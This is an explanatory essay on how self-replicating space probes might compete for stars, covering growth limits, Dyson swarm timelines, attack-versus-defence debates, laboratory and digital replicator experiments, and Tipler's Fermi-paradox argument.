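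## Speed, head starts and defence in a contest for resources

Even replicators that copied themselves perfectly could not keep doubling for long. At one doubling a year, a 1,000-tonne machine and its copies would equal the mass of the Galaxy's stars after 117 years, but a ship flying at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 500,000 years to get from the Galaxy's centre to its rim. For most of the contest between replicators and civilisations, the outcome would therefore depend on who reaches each star first and whether they can keep it.

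### When doubling stops

Crowding can end exponential growth within a few generations. Freitas and Merkle describe hexagonal factories that spread across a plain by building copies on the adjoining plots. After five generations the early factories have no free plots beside them, and only those at the edge can still build copies, so the total grows roughly as the square of the time. Starting at several distant sites delays this.

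In space, as Vallstrom noted, the cube of time sets the limit. If the ships move outwards at a speed V, and each cubic light year holds d usable star systems, the number of occupied systems after a time t is at most

N = (4/3)πd(Vt)³

Travel speed limits the replicators' growth early on. Near the Sun there is about one star for every 250 cubic light years. Replicators that double every 500 years and fly at a tenth of the speed of light would reach this limit after about 12,500 years, or 25 doublings, when they held some 33 million systems, well under a thousandth of the Galaxy. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last, because the frontier has to move out by another 26% to double the volume. That takes 26,000 years if the expansion is already 100,000 years old.

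Faster factories help much less after this point. Suppose probes take 100 years to fly ten light years, then stop for 10 years to build the next ones. A rival that needs 20 years at each stop advances only 8% more slowly. While growth was still exponential, the same difference would have left it far behind.

Replicators that stay on one planet run short of energy before travel matters. Taking the Earth apart against its own gravity needs about 2.2 × 10^32 joules. The sunlight that falls on the Earth would take about 41 million years to supply this, whereas the Sun's whole output would take about a week. To consume planets quickly, replicators therefore have to start by collecting sunlight in space. Waste heat would slow replicators on the Earth's surface long before a shortage of energy did, and this limit matters most for grey goo.

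### Dismantling Mercury and launching the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate how fast that could go. Their builders turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors beam power to Mercury, where machines use it to launch more material, which becomes more collectors. The calculation makes five assumptions:

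- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch arrives as usable power.
- A tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes on processing or goes to waste.
- Turning material into collectors and putting them in the right orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

With these assumptions, the builders finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years. The five-year delay affects the total time far more than the efficiencies do. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector gathers enough energy in about three days to launch the material for another square metre, so the builders spend most of the 31 years waiting for new collectors to come into service.

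Heat is a bigger problem than the paper allows. Armstrong and Sandberg worry about cooling Mercury's core, but nine-tenths of the power goes to processing or waste, and most of that ends up as heat. If all that heat were released at Mercury during the last four years, the surface would have to glow at about 13,000 K to shed it, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. At 1,000 K, shedding it would take more than 100,000 years. Builders could speed this up by processing the material in orbit and adding enormous radiators, but 31 years still looks far too optimistic. Even a delay of 100,000 years would hardly matter in a contest between galaxies, but people living in the same planetary system would face a very slow emergency instead of a sudden one.

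Once the swarm exists, it powers launchers that send replicating probes directly to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg consider replicators of 30 grams, a guess based on seeds and acorns, and 500 tonnes, based on Freitas's 1980 design. The table shows how long the swarm would have to run to launch probes at every galaxy within reach.

| How the probe slows down | Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | 30-gram replicators | 500-tonne replicators |
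|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

(Probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to distant galaxies. The fastest probes go out forty to a galaxy, because a speck of dust could destroy one.)

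Most of a probe's mass is the fuel it carries to slow down. With a fusion rocket, a probe delivering a 30-gram replicator would need a mass of 20 kilograms to stop from half the speed of light, and more than a billion tonnes to stop from 99% of the speed of light. With an antimatter rocket, stopping from 99% would take a probe of about 3 kilograms. A probe that could brake against a galaxy's magnetic field might need hardly any fuel.

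Direct launches also weaken the case for frontier selection, which needs many generations to work. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every star, because a long flight takes little more energy than a short one. They concede that dust inside the Galaxy might rule out launches straight from the Sun, but a few staging points further out would solve that problem.

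Nobody has built a 30-gram replicator, and nobody knows whether one could still work after lying dormant for a billion years. Engineers could learn a lot by building the smallest factory that makes all its own parts and by testing magnetic braking on an ordinary spacecraft.

### What a head start is worth

A new replicator starts far behind any established civilisation, but doubling closes the gap quickly. If the total mass of a one-tonne replicator and its copies doubled every year, they would match a defender with 10^15 tonnes of industry in about 50 years, since 2^50 is about 1.1 × 10^15.

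| Year | Replicators, in tonnes | Defender's advantage in mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | a trillion to one |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 930,000 to one |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 910 to one |
| 45 | 35 trillion | 28 to one |
| 50 | 1,100 trillion | 0.9 to one |

A defender that notices in year 10 has to destroy about as much machinery as a large ship would hold, but one that notices in year 45 and takes five years to respond faces an opponent equal to itself.

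The real deadline would come earlier. If the defender can spare only 1% of its industry, and destroying a tonne of replicators takes a hundred tonnes of equipment, it has to act by about year 36. A thousand times as much industry would delay that deadline by only ten years. Noticing the replicators ten years sooner would gain the defender as much time, and better telescopes are probably cheaper than a thousand times as many factories.

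These figures assume that the defender's industry stays the same size. If it doubled every two years, the replicators would need about 100 years to catch up. If it doubled every year, as the replicators do, they would never catch up. Either side might run out of material first.

Early detection doesn't help if the defender is too far away to act in time. If the same replicator started in an empty system ten light years away, its first light would take ten years to reach the defender, and a force flying at a tenth of the speed of light would take another hundred years to get there. In a system like the Sun's, replicators that double yearly would use up all the planets in about 81 years, if energy and heat allowed. They would then outweigh the defender's industry by more than two billion to one, however early the defender had noticed them.

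The defender therefore needs a station in every system, with permission to act without waiting for orders. Material is not an obstacle, since a million-tonne station at each of 100 billion stars would use about 4% of the mass of our asteroid belt. Getting the stations there is harder, and the obvious method is to send stations that build more stations. These would themselves be von Neumann probes, so the defender would have to worry about copying errors and stolen control codes in its own machines.

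A civilisation might also decide not to settle space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that the governments, companies or armies in charge of friendly AI systems might not want to do so, or might have no mandate to. A rival that did settle space could collect far more energy, because the Sun gives off about two billion times as much as reaches the Earth.

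Even a short head start on a Dyson swarm might matter. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought the first to start one would have a high chance of a decisive advantage. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, the collectors double roughly every eight months on average, so a rival who began a year later would have about a third as many, which is perhaps not a decisive deficit. If the rival began ten years later, the leader would have tens of thousands of times as many. If heat forces everyone to build more slowly, each year of lead gives a smaller advantage.

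A replicator's behaviour while it is small depends on its kind. A fixed design would grow wherever it landed, and would do so visibly unless its builders had designed it to hide. A strategic replicator would look for an unwatched system and might keep its factories cold until it was ready. If defenders kept destroying the most visible colonies of an evolving replicator but missed a few others, they would be selecting for colonies that are harder to detect. Estimating how early defenders could detect a replicator requires knowing how much heat a young factory gives off, which will remain unknown until there is a realistic design.

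### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

Interstellar conflict is defence-dominant if holding a place takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Millidge (2025) argues for defence dominance in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* by imagining a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each side controls its whole galaxy and has all the technology that known physics permits. He considers three weapons.

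A laser attack gives no warning, because the target can't see the beam before it hits. But the attacker aims with information 2.5 million years old, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit stars, planets and anything else on a predictable orbit, but the attacker couldn't predict the position of a habitat that changes course at random every few thousand years.

Projectiles moving close to the speed of light can steer towards a target as they approach, but their light arrives first, so the defender can see them coming. The defender only has to blind them or push them slightly off course to make them miss. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* describes them as "cheap to deflect, expensive to launch".

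The third weapon, and the most important here, is small von Neumann probes, which an invader could send after a bombardment to settle among the wreckage, multiply and build lasers at close range. Millidge compares this to an infection. But the probes would have to slow down, and braking from near light speed would make them conspicuous for thousands of years. They would then have to find material in a galaxy whose owners had claimed it long ago and were watching for anyone gathering it.

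*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, disputes much of the physics but accepts the conclusion as probably right. It says a laser beam spreads much more than Millidge supposes, and a short calculation supports this. An infrared beam from a mirror 5,000 kilometres wide would be more than ten million kilometres across when it reached Andromeda. Focusing it to a few hundred kilometres would take an array nearly as wide as the Earth's distance from the Sun. The critique also rejects Millidge's idea of sheltering behind black holes, because their gravity bends light around them and can focus it.

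Its objection to deflection is weaker. It estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10^20 joules, which is a large amount of energy. But accelerating the projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10^26 joules, so the attacker would still use a million times more energy than the defender.

The critique's best point is that Millidge assumes two equal sides, when real opponents would probably be unequal. He concedes that an unprepared civilisation could lose almost everything in a first strike. Earth is unprepared, and its predictable orbit makes it easy to target.

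He also thinks the balance is much finer between neighbouring stars, and the reason is easy to see from the warning time. A projectile that travels a distance d at a speed v arrives later than its own light by

d/v − d/c

where c is the speed of light. From Andromeda, at 90% of light speed, the defender could have up to 280,000 years of warning. From a star ten light years away it would have 13 months at most, and at 99% of light speed only 37 days. Runaway replicators would first meet their neighbours at these short distances, where the argument for defence is weakest.

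The pseudonymous essayist Gwern draws the opposite conclusion from short warning times in *Colder War*, arguing that mutual deterrence would fail in space and pre-emptive strikes would be nearly certain because defenders would not see an attack coming until too late. That is plausible for people on planets, but less so for a civilisation with thousands of hidden habitats, which could strike back after losing every planet it had.

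Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* covers conflict within a planetary system, where distance and energy requirements would make a full assault difficult. But habitats are so fragile that one hole could kill thousands, and an enemy could also cut off their supplies. Inkstick Media's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites favour the defender. Dispersal therefore seems to help in Earth orbit, but this is weak evidence about weapons that cross light years.

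Carlsmith says people keep telling him they are confident that space war favours defence, and their confidence surprises him. He offers no calculation of his own, but he worries that if they are wrong, locusts would enjoy building weapons too much to agree on limits, and their neighbours would have to keep up with them indefinitely. His caution seems justified, because every published estimate depends on technology that nobody has built, and an unexpected weapon could overturn it. If someone found a way to make stars explode, for instance, a civilisation that was hard to conquer could still be destroyed.

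### What defence would leave for other things

How much a civilisation can spend on things besides survival depends on the ratio of the resources needed for attack to those needed for defence. Suppose an attacker must use k times the resources that the owner of a star system has spent on defending it. If the owner spends 1/k of the system's resources on defence, an attacker has to use up as much as the system contains. With k at 100, the owner can keep 99% for other purposes. With k at 10 it can keep 90%, and with k at 2 only half. If attack takes no more resources than defence, the owner has nothing left for other purposes.

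A replicator that counts copies would gain nothing by attacking a system defended like this, even if it could bring the forces of a thousand systems against one. Millidge makes the same point about a machine that wants paperclips, which would end up with more of them by not attacking. Carlsmith's locust might attack anyway, since it enjoys the burning, but it would use up its own territory. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defence dominance at 80% and estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. This assumes that all the value is lost if defence does not dominate and none is lost if it does.

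Defence by dispersal would hamper sophisticated civilisations more than simple replicators. Millidge's safe civilisation has to take its stars apart for fuel and scatter its people among billions of wandering habitats. Large, fast minds need their parts close together to keep signal delays short, but a dense mind is an easy target. A swarm of simple machines loses much less by scattering. If the payload is an enormous, fast mind, its owners may have to choose between protecting it and keeping it fast.

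A strong defence would protect established replicators too. A civilisation that arrived late in a galaxy full of them might find them as hard to remove as any other established occupant, unless their design was fixed and the newcomers found a weakness in it.

Some of these questions could be answered by calculation now. Physicists could work out how tightly a real array can focus a beam and how much a habitat can change course. Strategists could rerun Millidge's war model with unequal sides ten light years apart, which would be more informative about replicators than another war between equal galaxies.

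### The race for unclaimed stars

If settled star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first keeps them. The greater the defender's advantage, the more it matters who reaches the empty systems first, and an agent willing to use all its resources for speed might take most of them without fighting anyone.

Participants in a 2026 forum discussion disagreed about whether using more resources would help. One held that a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at close to the speed of light, so using more would gain little. Another replied that even if more speed stopped helping, extra probes and armed escorts might still win a larger share of the contested resources, and offered a small model.

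Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns an amount c of its own half, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burn. Player A ends up with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B)

Each player's best choice is to burn 0.25, half of what it owns. They split the new galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to burn almost nothing, they would have finished with about 1 each.

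If a locust that burns its whole 0.5 replaces one player, the other player's best reply is to burn about 0.21, which wins it 29% of the new galaxy. It keeps another 0.29 at home, so it finishes with 0.59, while the locust has 0.71 of a galaxy and nothing left at home. The locust comes out ahead, but by much less than one might fear, although the gap could widen if they then raced for a third galaxy.

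The model's result depends on the assumption that burning more resources always wins a larger share, but the gains from speed alone shrink quickly. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes 3.5 times as much energy. Over a billion light years, it gains about nine million years, which is plenty of time to fill a galaxy before the slower probes arrive. Each additional nine gains only a tenth as much time as the one before. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% gains about 90,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross a large galaxy, so there is little benefit in going faster still.

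Extending Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter design to 99.999% of light speed would require a probe of about 1.4 tonnes for each 30-gram replicator. Launching these probes at every reachable galaxy would take a little over two years of the swarm's power, compared with two hours for the slower version. For 500-tonne replicators it would take about 40 million years, which is still under 1% of the Sun's lifetime. These figures ignore the extra damage from dust, which might make such speeds impossible. The first participant therefore seems to be right about speed, provided that antimatter rockets work. With fusion rockets, even stopping from 99% of light speed would take too much fuel for anyone, including the locusts.

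After spending some time on the question, a third participant had come to think there was about a 30% chance that uncoordinated settlers would waste most of the Galaxy's resources. He noted that Hanson's papers include no estimate of how much the race would use up, and that it could be less than a millionth of those resources. A star is hard to burn quickly, so settlers in a hurry might use only the light it gives off while they are there. He thought that sending ever more ships to fight over each new system might still be ruinous, and that nobody yet had a strong argument either way.

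The number of ships is therefore the more important unknown. If one small probe can claim a system and fortify it before the next arrives, a civilisation could put almost none of its resources into the race and still hold its share against a locust. If ten probes arriving together can push out one that landed a year earlier, both sides will keep sending more. Which of these is true depends on how long a 30-gram or 500-tonne seed takes to build its first working defences, which no one has estimated.

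## What living and digital replicators show about simplicity and variety

Nobody can test how self-replicating star probes would compete, but biologists and programmers have run many small contests between simple replicators and more complex or varied ones, using viral RNA, bacteria and computer programs. Sometimes the simplest replicator won quickly. In other cases it lost, or needed the rivals it was displacing. The results depended much on how many of the replicators' needs the experimenters supplied.

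### A virus with nothing to do but multiply

The virus Qβ infects bacteria and carries its genes on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Some of those genes encode the proteins that package the virus, and one encodes part of its replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to this RNA if the only demand on it were "the Biblical injunction, multiply", as fast as possible.

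They put the RNA in a test tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes they moved 8% of the mixture to a tube with fresh supplies. They made 74 such transfers and gradually shortened the wait to five minutes, so the molecules that finished copying soonest contributed most to the next tube.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced infectious RNA. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of their original length and their numbers grew 15 times as fast. Their shorter length accounted for a factor of about six. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from making more RNA by weight in the same time, perhaps because the molecules had come to work better with the enzyme. Random fragments of Qβ RNA can't complete the copying process, so the molecules weren't mere scraps of the original.

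This is probably the clearest demonstration that selection can strip a replicator of its payload. The RNA lost the genes for its packaging proteins, which carry the virus between cells and are useless in a test tube. It also lost the gene for its own copying enzyme, which it could do without only because the experimenters added finished enzyme to every tube. Engineers would call the enzyme a vitamin, meaning a part that a replicator needs but gets from outside. Without it the molecules would have stopped multiplying, and a factory at an empty star would have no such supplier.

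### One clone for thousands of years

A cancer is a lineage of cells that multiplies without doing its work for the body, and it normally dies with its host. The canine transmissible venereal tumour survives because living cancer cells pass from dog to dog during mating. Baez-Ortega and colleagues, in *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (2019), compared the genes of 546 of these tumours and estimated that the dog from which they all descend lived between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago. The Sanger Institute's *11,000-year-old living dog cancer reveals its secrets* (2014) gives an older estimate and describes how the cancer stayed in one isolated population of dogs for most of its history, then spread around the world in the last 500 years, possibly with seafarers' dogs.

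So a copier that does nothing for its host can last for thousands of years. Its behaviour is simple, but each cell has the elaborate machinery of a mammalian cell, and the host supplies food and oxygen. Transmissible cancers are also extremely rare in nature, according to the Sanger Institute, so most such lineages presumably fail.

The dog tumour may also be getting worse at surviving. Baez-Ortega and colleagues found that chance, more than selection, now determines which of its mutations spread. A lineage that reproduces without sex can't combine the undamaged parts of two members, so slightly harmful mutations can accumulate. In many Western countries the tumour largely disappeared during the twentieth century after people brought free-roaming dogs under control. This cut off its route to new hosts, so people didn't have to outgrow the cancer or match its evolution.

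Clonal crops have a different weakness. Banana exporters once relied on a single clone, Gros Michel, so a soil fungus that could infect one plant could infect them all. After the fungus ruined plantations across Latin America, exporters switched to Cavendish, a clone that resisted it. A different strain of the fungus now kills Cavendish plants. People spread these clones across continents by planting them, and kept the industry alive by turning to other varieties. A replicator with a fixed design would share the clones' weakness but would have no grower to replace it with another variety.

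### When copiers have to make their own enzyme

In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) used the replicase of the same virus, but their RNA had to carry the gene for the enzyme's catalytic part. They enclosed the RNA in water droplets in oil, with a protein-making kit assembled from bacterial components. Every five hours they diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred hard, so that droplets merged and split. The experiment ran for 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours.

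Copying errors soon produced shorter RNAs that had lost the replicase gene. These parasites could multiply only with enzyme made from another RNA, called a host. Molecules without the gene took over in the 1967 experiment, but they could not do so here because a droplet containing only parasites makes no enzyme.

For the first 190 rounds, the host lineages rose and fell, at times dropping from almost the whole host population to undetectable levels. After that, five lineages, three hosts and two parasites, coexisted fairly stably. One host's enzyme copied all five. Two more runs, started from a mixture saved at round 76, also ended with several coexisting lineages, although their mutations differed.

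When the researchers started again with one pure RNA from each lineage, two hosts (A and B) and two parasites persisted for at least 22 rounds, while the third host died out. One parasite can use only B's enzyme, while the general parasite can use either host's. The researchers then simulated removing each of the four survivors.

| RNA removed | What tends to die out | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Host A | The general parasite | B's own parasite multiplies better on B |
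| Host B | B's own parasite | It has no other host |
| B's own parasite | Host A | B copies slightly faster and resists the general parasite better |
| The general parasite | Host B, then B's own parasite | The remaining parasite burdens only B, so A wins |

The parasites therefore helped both hosts survive, because each parasite held back a host that would otherwise have displaced the other host. Laboratory evidence for the table is limited. Removing host B had the predicted effect, but when the researchers tried to remove any of the other three, it soon reappeared through contamination or new mutation.

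Related models give some support to this result. In simulations for a follow-up study, *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, a host and a parasite could persist together under a wider range of conditions than two hosts could. *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II* explains why droplets may matter. Parasites outcompete hosts inside a droplet, but droplets full of parasites do badly against droplets without them, so complexity needs selection among groups as well as within them. Spatial patterns can have a similar effect.

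A varied community may even keep parasites out. *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* describes simulated RNAs on a surface, each of which helps make the building blocks that all of them need. The communities that evolved were highly resistant to invaders that contributed nothing. This is encouraging for alliances, but the RNAs had to cooperate to copy themselves at all, and self-sufficient civilisations would not.

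### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world for self-copying programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he started it with a single program of 80 instructions in a memory that could hold 60,000. Each program received slices of processor time, copied itself into free memory and occasionally made mistakes. When the memory was nearly full, the system deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors.

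The ancestor could only copy itself, but an even simpler program exploited it. One flipped bit could make a program treat the start of its copying routine as its own end, so that it measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the routine. Programs in Tierra could run their neighbours' code but not overwrite it, so these offspring used the copying routine of any full-length program nearby. They multiplied faster than their hosts, and the two populations then rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

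A long series of attacks and defences followed. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Other programs captured the processors of parasites that tried to use them, driving the parasites extinct. Among the close relatives that remained, 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves only next to others of their kind. Then 27-instruction cheats settled between these cooperating neighbours and took over their processors.

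To test whether parasites preserve variety, Ray turned mutation off and ran 20 kinds of host of different lengths together. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. This was a single comparison, but it agrees with the RNA simulations.

Tierra also shows how much the rules can affect which programs win. Giving every program the same slice of processor time favoured short ones. When Ray made the slices proportional to length, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for a long time (up to 1.44 billion instructions in one run) before programs of 400 to 800 instructions suddenly replaced them. In two populations, the programs later grew even longer and the populations died out, probably because the programs had become too long to copy accurately at Tierra's fixed mutation rate.

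Extra length can even help a program copy itself faster. Ray found a program that had evolved a trick called "unrolling the loop" at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions. Human programmers use the same trick when they write out a repeated step several times. This makes the code longer, but the computer doesn't have to check after every step whether to repeat it. Selection for faster copying can therefore produce a more complicated copier, even when it carries no payload.

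### Toxic bacteria on plates and in flasks

Stanford University's *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods* describes an experiment, published in 2002 by biologists at Stanford and Yale, with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that compete like the moves in rock-paper-scissors. One strain makes a toxin that kills the second. The third is resistant to the toxin, but the second outgrows it, because the mutation that makes it resistant probably also makes it worse at absorbing nutrients. The resistant strain still outgrows the toxin-maker.

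The biologists grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. On some plates they preserved the spatial pattern by pressing each day's growth onto velvet, then a fresh plate onto the same velvet. All three strains survived in large numbers on these plates, in patches that advanced into one another. In shaken flasks, only the resistant strain was still detectable at the end. In a third treatment, they scrambled the pattern by pressing each plate onto the velvet at several angles, and the result was much the same as in the flasks. So the plates preserved variety because the bacteria interacted only with their neighbours, not because they grew on a surface.

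The flasks were a rich, uniform environment, yet the fastest copier lost because one of its rivals could poison it. The simple RNA of 1967 faced no such rival in its tube. One limit of the bacterial experiment is that the biologists stopped it after a week, when the sensitive strain had produced many resistant mutants. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) modelled the same kind of contest in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* and found that all three types could coexist if individuals moved slowly, but not once their mobility passed a threshold.

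### Core War

In the 1984 programming game Core War, two or more programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. They take turns executing one instruction each, and any warrior can overwrite any cell. A warrior loses when it tries to execute an invalid instruction, which an opponent may have placed in memory.

Some warriors bomb the memory with invalid instructions, some scan for an opponent before attacking, and some copy themselves repeatedly. Players call these stones, scissors and papers. A paper usually beats a stone because it makes new copies faster than scattered bombs destroy the old ones. It tends to lose to scissors, which find the copies and disable them in bulk. Stones are small and hard to find, so they often destroy scissors first. These are only tendencies, and good players combine the strategies, but copying is one strategy among several and has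 a known counter.

Ray thought Core War programs were unlikely to evolve, because random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break it. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues had a language model write the changes instead. They tested each new program in battle and kept the best of each behavioural type for further changes.

One experiment evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a typical one beat or tied with only 27.9% by itself. Most were therefore specialists that did well against the opponent they had evolved to beat and badly against others.

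The researchers then evolved warriors in successive rounds, each of which had to fight all the previous champions at once. Over 96 runs, the champions became better at beating human-written warriors they had not faced before, and one beat about 80% of them. Fighting all the previous champions, rather than only the latest, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

Changing opposition therefore favoured generalists. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as different as before. The convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by comparing many runs. Still, it suggests that an arms race between clever opponents might not fill the Galaxy with different ways of life, because the opponents could arrive at similar strategies from different starting points.

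The strongest warriors in these runs tended to use little of the memory and start many parallel processes, all of which an enemy had to stop. One combined copying with bombing. These results give some support to the idea that numbers are a defence, but not to relying on copying alone.

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, describe how a population without variety can go in circles forever without improving. If every member always plays rock, a mutant that always plays paper takes over, and scissors can then replace paper. They argue that a diverse population forces its members to find better strategies. They support this with reasoning rather than an experiment, but Kumar and colleagues found something similar when each new warrior had to face many earlier champions.

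### How far this applies to designed machines

A replicator can discard whatever its surroundings reliably supply. The first machines to reach a star system with no replicators would find only raw materials there, so selection could remove their payload but very little of the factory. Once the system was full of finished machines, a smaller device that used their factories to copy itself could multiply much faster, like the parasites in Tierra. Selection for extreme simplicity would therefore be strongest in places that replicators had already filled, and the simplest machines would depend on more complicated ones.

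Distance should help variety persist between stars, because machines that fly only to the next star interact mainly with their neighbours, as the bacteria did on the undisturbed plates. Within one planetary system, machines could mix in a few years, and one kind might take over. Launching probes directly from one sun to every reachable galaxy, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, would also spread a single design far beyond its neighbourhood. Distance alone would not protect a slow or weak design, though, because the bacteria also needed rivals that each had a weakness another could exploit.

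Counting doublings suggests that simplification can happen much sooner than diversification. To make up for dilution, the 1967 RNA had to double about 3.6 times per transfer, and it lost its infectivity after roughly 15 doublings. The RNA in droplets had to double about 2.3 times per round, and its lineages settled into coexistence only after some 440 doublings. Matloff's probes would occupy most of the Galaxy's star systems after 36 doublings. If machines evolved at similar rates per doubling, they could lose their payloads during the expansion but would not form a stable community until long after it had ended. However, the viral enzyme makes far more copying errors than a sensible engineer would allow, so both processes could be much slower in machines.

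A fixed-design replicator with a well-protected description wouldn't evolve, so the banana clones are a better comparison for it. In the 1967 experiment, the shortened RNA bound strongly to the virus's copying enzyme, and Mills and colleagues proposed using such molecules to interfere with the complete virus. A defender could similarly send replicators a short set of instructions that kept their factories busy making something harmless. This would work only if the factories accepted instructions from outside, and a careful designer would make them check any they received. The defender would also have to make sure that the instructions it sent didn't evolve into a new problem.

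Foresight makes the biggest difference for a strategic replicator. The viral RNA lost its packaging genes because they were useless then, and it could not get them back. A strategic replicator could keep designs for tools it hadn't needed in a million years, since storing them takes very little material. It could also anticipate the rock-paper-scissors cycle and prepare all three strategies before it met an opponent.

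The warriors in *Digital Red Queen* come closest to this case, but they didn't plan anything. A language model proposed changes to them without access to the battle results, and the older champions never adapted. The goal was also to be the last program running, not to make the most copies.

None of these experiments shows that a payload would survive. The extra RNAs and bacterial strains lasted because they multiplied well alongside others, not because anyone valued them. Their survival is evidence that a universe of replicators might be more varied than people fear, but not that it would contain music or friendship. Programmers could use Core War to test how much a payload handicaps its carrier, by making some warriors spend part of their turns on a calculation unrelated to the battle. If generalists could spend a tenth of their turns this way and still win almost as often, a civilisation's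 other aims might handicap it less in a fight than exponential growth suggests.

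## What the absence of visible replicators in space tells us

Laboratory contests between replicators last days or months, but a contest between star probes could already have happened. If someone on the far side of the Galaxy had launched a replicator a billion years ago, its descendants would have had time to reach every star, including the Sun. Astronomers have found no sign of them. In the early 1980s Frank Tipler concluded that no other intelligent beings exist, while Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that intelligent beings would be too prudent to build such machines. Others have since suggested that the machines hide, hunt or haven't reached us yet.

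### Tipler's argument

In *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of his 1980 paper, Tipler (1981) argued against people who expected to pick up radio messages from other civilisations. He argued that anyone who could send such messages would also have rockets at least as good as ours, and within about a century would have a machine with roughly human intelligence that could build anything, including itself. They would then need to pay only for the first few probes. Tipler thought three would be enough, costing about $3 billion in total, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme.

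His estimate of how fast the probes would spread uses the distance between neighbouring stars, d, the speed of a probe, v, and the time it takes to build the next ones, t. On average the expansion advances at

d / (d/v + t)

If stars are five light years apart, and probes fly at 5% of the speed of light and spend 100 years building copies at each stop, each step takes 200 years and the probes cross the Galaxy in 4 million years. A chemical rocket that swings past Jupiter and the Sun would reach only 0.03% of the speed of light, so each flight would take more than 16,000 years and the crossing about 300 million. A slow first probe could also build faster ones when it arrived, so the speed of the builders' own rockets need not limit the later flights. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that even at the speed of the Voyager spacecraft, probes could have reached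 every star within 2 billion years, and the Galaxy is several times older than that.

Tipler then used the absence of probes to limit how common civilisations could be. Roughly 10^11 stars are old enough for a civilisation to have arisen there and for its probes to have reached us. As none have arrived, he put the chance of a civilisation arising at no more than about one in 10^11 per star, which leaves about one civilisation in the Galaxy, our own. The limit should be a little looser, because a galaxy that produced three probe-building civilisations on average would still produce none about 5% of the time. More importantly, the limit applies only to civilisations that build probes, so Tipler also had to argue that practically all civilisations would build them.

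He considered whether the builders might fear losing control of their probes, and offered three answers. They could design the probes so that any copy that lost its controlling program would never start working. They could have the probes found colonies of the builders' species, which would destroy any runaways. Or they could stop worrying, because an escaped machine would be an intelligent being made of metal, with as much right to freedom as anyone else. The third answer might suit a strategic replicator willing to live alongside others, but it would not comfort people facing an evolving one that had lost its intelligence and still consumed resources.

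### Whether everyone would refuse

Sagan and Newman called their 1983 reply "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" because they thought Tipler had treated humanity as special without good reason. As Centauri Dreams explains, they also thought he had assumed far too slow a rate of copying. At a realistic rate, unchecked probes would by now be consuming a huge fraction of the Galaxy's raw materials. They argued that any species clever enough to build the probes would see that building them was suicidal, so it would not build them or let anyone else do so.

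Tipler's own figures support the first part of the reply. If a 1,000-tonne machine and its descendants doubled every 100 years, their total mass would equal that of our asteroid belt after about 5,100 years and that of all the planets after about 7,100. Waste heat would slow them, but hardly enough to matter over millions of years. Unless something limited the copying, the probes would consume the Galaxy's planets almost as soon as they reached them.

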